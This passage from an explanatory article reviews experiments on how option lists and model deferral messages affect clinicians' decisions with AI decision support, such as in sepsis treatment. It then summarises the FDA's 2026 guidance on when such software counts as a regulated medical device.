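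Altinger and colleagues measured whether physicians left the current plan. They used no AI and told physicians that there was no single right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues measured whether physicians chose well, so the two results are compatible. A list of options can make physicians more willing to change treatment without helping them recognize the best one.

As one explanation, Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may mentally group the drugs into one category and take the number of options in it as a hint. They cite an earlier experiment in which grouping aggressive treatments on one line, while listing the preferred ones separately, made doctors 11 percentage points less likely to choose the aggressive ones. A sepsis policy might list three vasopressor doses and one option without a vasopressor because clinicians happened to have used all three doses often enough for the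 policy to include them. Doctors could take this as advice to start a vasopressor, although the policy rates all four options as nearly equal.

### When the model defers

An abstaining policy is safe only if clinicians decide at least as well after it abstains as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, which can occur together, and each has its own standard treatment. An AI model rated how likely each cause was.

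Each clinician first decided three cases without AI, then six with it. One randomly assigned group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table covers only decisions on causes for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
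|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the model deferred, clinicians no longer gave the extra unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They missed 31% of needed treatments without AI and 42% when the model deferred, a significant increase. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but this change was not significant.

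Clinicians had been told explicitly what the message meant, and they had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. Many may still have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still visible drew attention to the other causes.

The message also seems to have warned clinicians that the case was difficult, since they rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.17 without AI). But they apparently became less willing to treat.

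Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but experienced users were also more often physicians, so their experience with the tools may not explain the smaller increase. The cases without AI also always came first, so fatigue could account for some of the difference between aided and unaided decisions. However, fatigue would not obviously increase missed treatments while leaving unneeded ones unchanged.

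The deferral rule was also unrealistically good, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would hide more correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

### Deferral as a warning

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found a more favorable reaction. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The researchers used 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's own guess was right for half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The paper gives the accuracies for the first two messages, and the other two can be calculated from its averages.

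| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its guess | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think participants inferred that the photograph was difficult and looked more carefully. Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy, mainly because wrong guesses misled people more than correct ones helped them.

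The last row is relevant to Sargeant and colleagues' proposal to show every prediction and attach a warning to uncertain ones. In this experiment, showing the guess with the warning removed most of the warning's benefit. The same could happen if a sepsis system showed a poorly supported dose marked "low confidence". However, the participants were not clinicians, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact results to hold for other tasks.

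In the wildlife study, the model withheld its answer to the only question, whereas in the hospital study it answered some questions about a patient and deferred on others. This difference may explain the studies' results, because only the hospital clinicians could compare a visible prediction with a missing one. A sepsis policy that recommends a fluid volume but abstains on vasopressors would also allow that comparison. If clinicians read the abstention as "no vasopressor needed", they might start the drug too late. No one seems to have tested this in sepsis.

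Even a small effect could matter, because a cautious policy abstains often. In the earlier example with 5% coverage and 18 decisions per stay, the policy abstained about 17 times per stay, and its recommendations raised survival by about 0.6 percentage points. If each abstention lowered survival by just 0.04 points, the gain would disappear, and off-policy evaluation would not detect the loss.

If a system avoids the message by showing nothing when it abstains, clinicians who are used to prompts may take the silence as reassurance. US regulators call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Stating the reason for an abstention, such as "fewer than 20 similar patients", might prevent both misreadings, but neither experiment tested this.

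### How US rules treat lists, single directives and urgent care

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, decision support software has not legally counted as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgement instead of replacing it. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

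FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* quotes a passage from the FDA's 2022 guidance that classed software as a device if it gave one specific output "rather than a list of options". *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, adds that time-critical recommendations failed the same criterion, which concerned supporting judgement.

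The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out its current position, which is not legally binding.

| Output | FDA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A list of options, ranked or not | Not a device if the software meets all four criteria |
| One recommendation, when only one option is clinically appropriate | Fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if the software meets the others |
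| One directive, when several options are appropriate | A device |
| Advice for a critical, time-sensitive decision | A device, even if it is a list |

Urgency now matters mainly under the fourth criterion, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A correction on January 29 removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the criteria.

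Under the guidance, for example, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can fall outside device regulation, but software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. A policy that recommends vasopressor doses during septic shock would probably also count as a device, however many options it lists, because the decision is urgent.

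Such a policy might also fail the first criterion. The FDA counts hourly readings of pulse and oxygen, and repeated blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours, as patterns. A sepsis policy that follows blood pressure and lactate from one four-hour block to the next may also be analyzing a pattern, although the FDA acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear. A hospital can still use software that counts as a device, but the developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval first.

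For less urgent decisions, the exception for single recommendations is hard to apply to set-valued policies. Tang and colleagues' sepsis policy offered only one treatment in half of its states, but doctors might still consider some of the excluded treatments appropriate, since treatments were left out if they had too few cases or fell outside the margin. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so a developer can't be sure when the exception applies.

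According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics of the older rule complained that it forced developers to add artificial choices where guidelines pointed to one best treatment. The developer of a set-valued policy might have to add an option that falls outside the near-optimality margin just to avoid showing a single treatment.

The FDA favors lists because they leave the decision to the clinician. The experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues provides no evidence that lists protect physicians' judgement better than a single recommendation, at least in difficult sepsis cases.

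The FDA also recommends that software alert clinicians to missing or unexpected data, so that they can judge how far to trust its output. For example, if a policy abstains because nobody has measured the patient's lactate, the software could list the missing test, which the clinician could then order.
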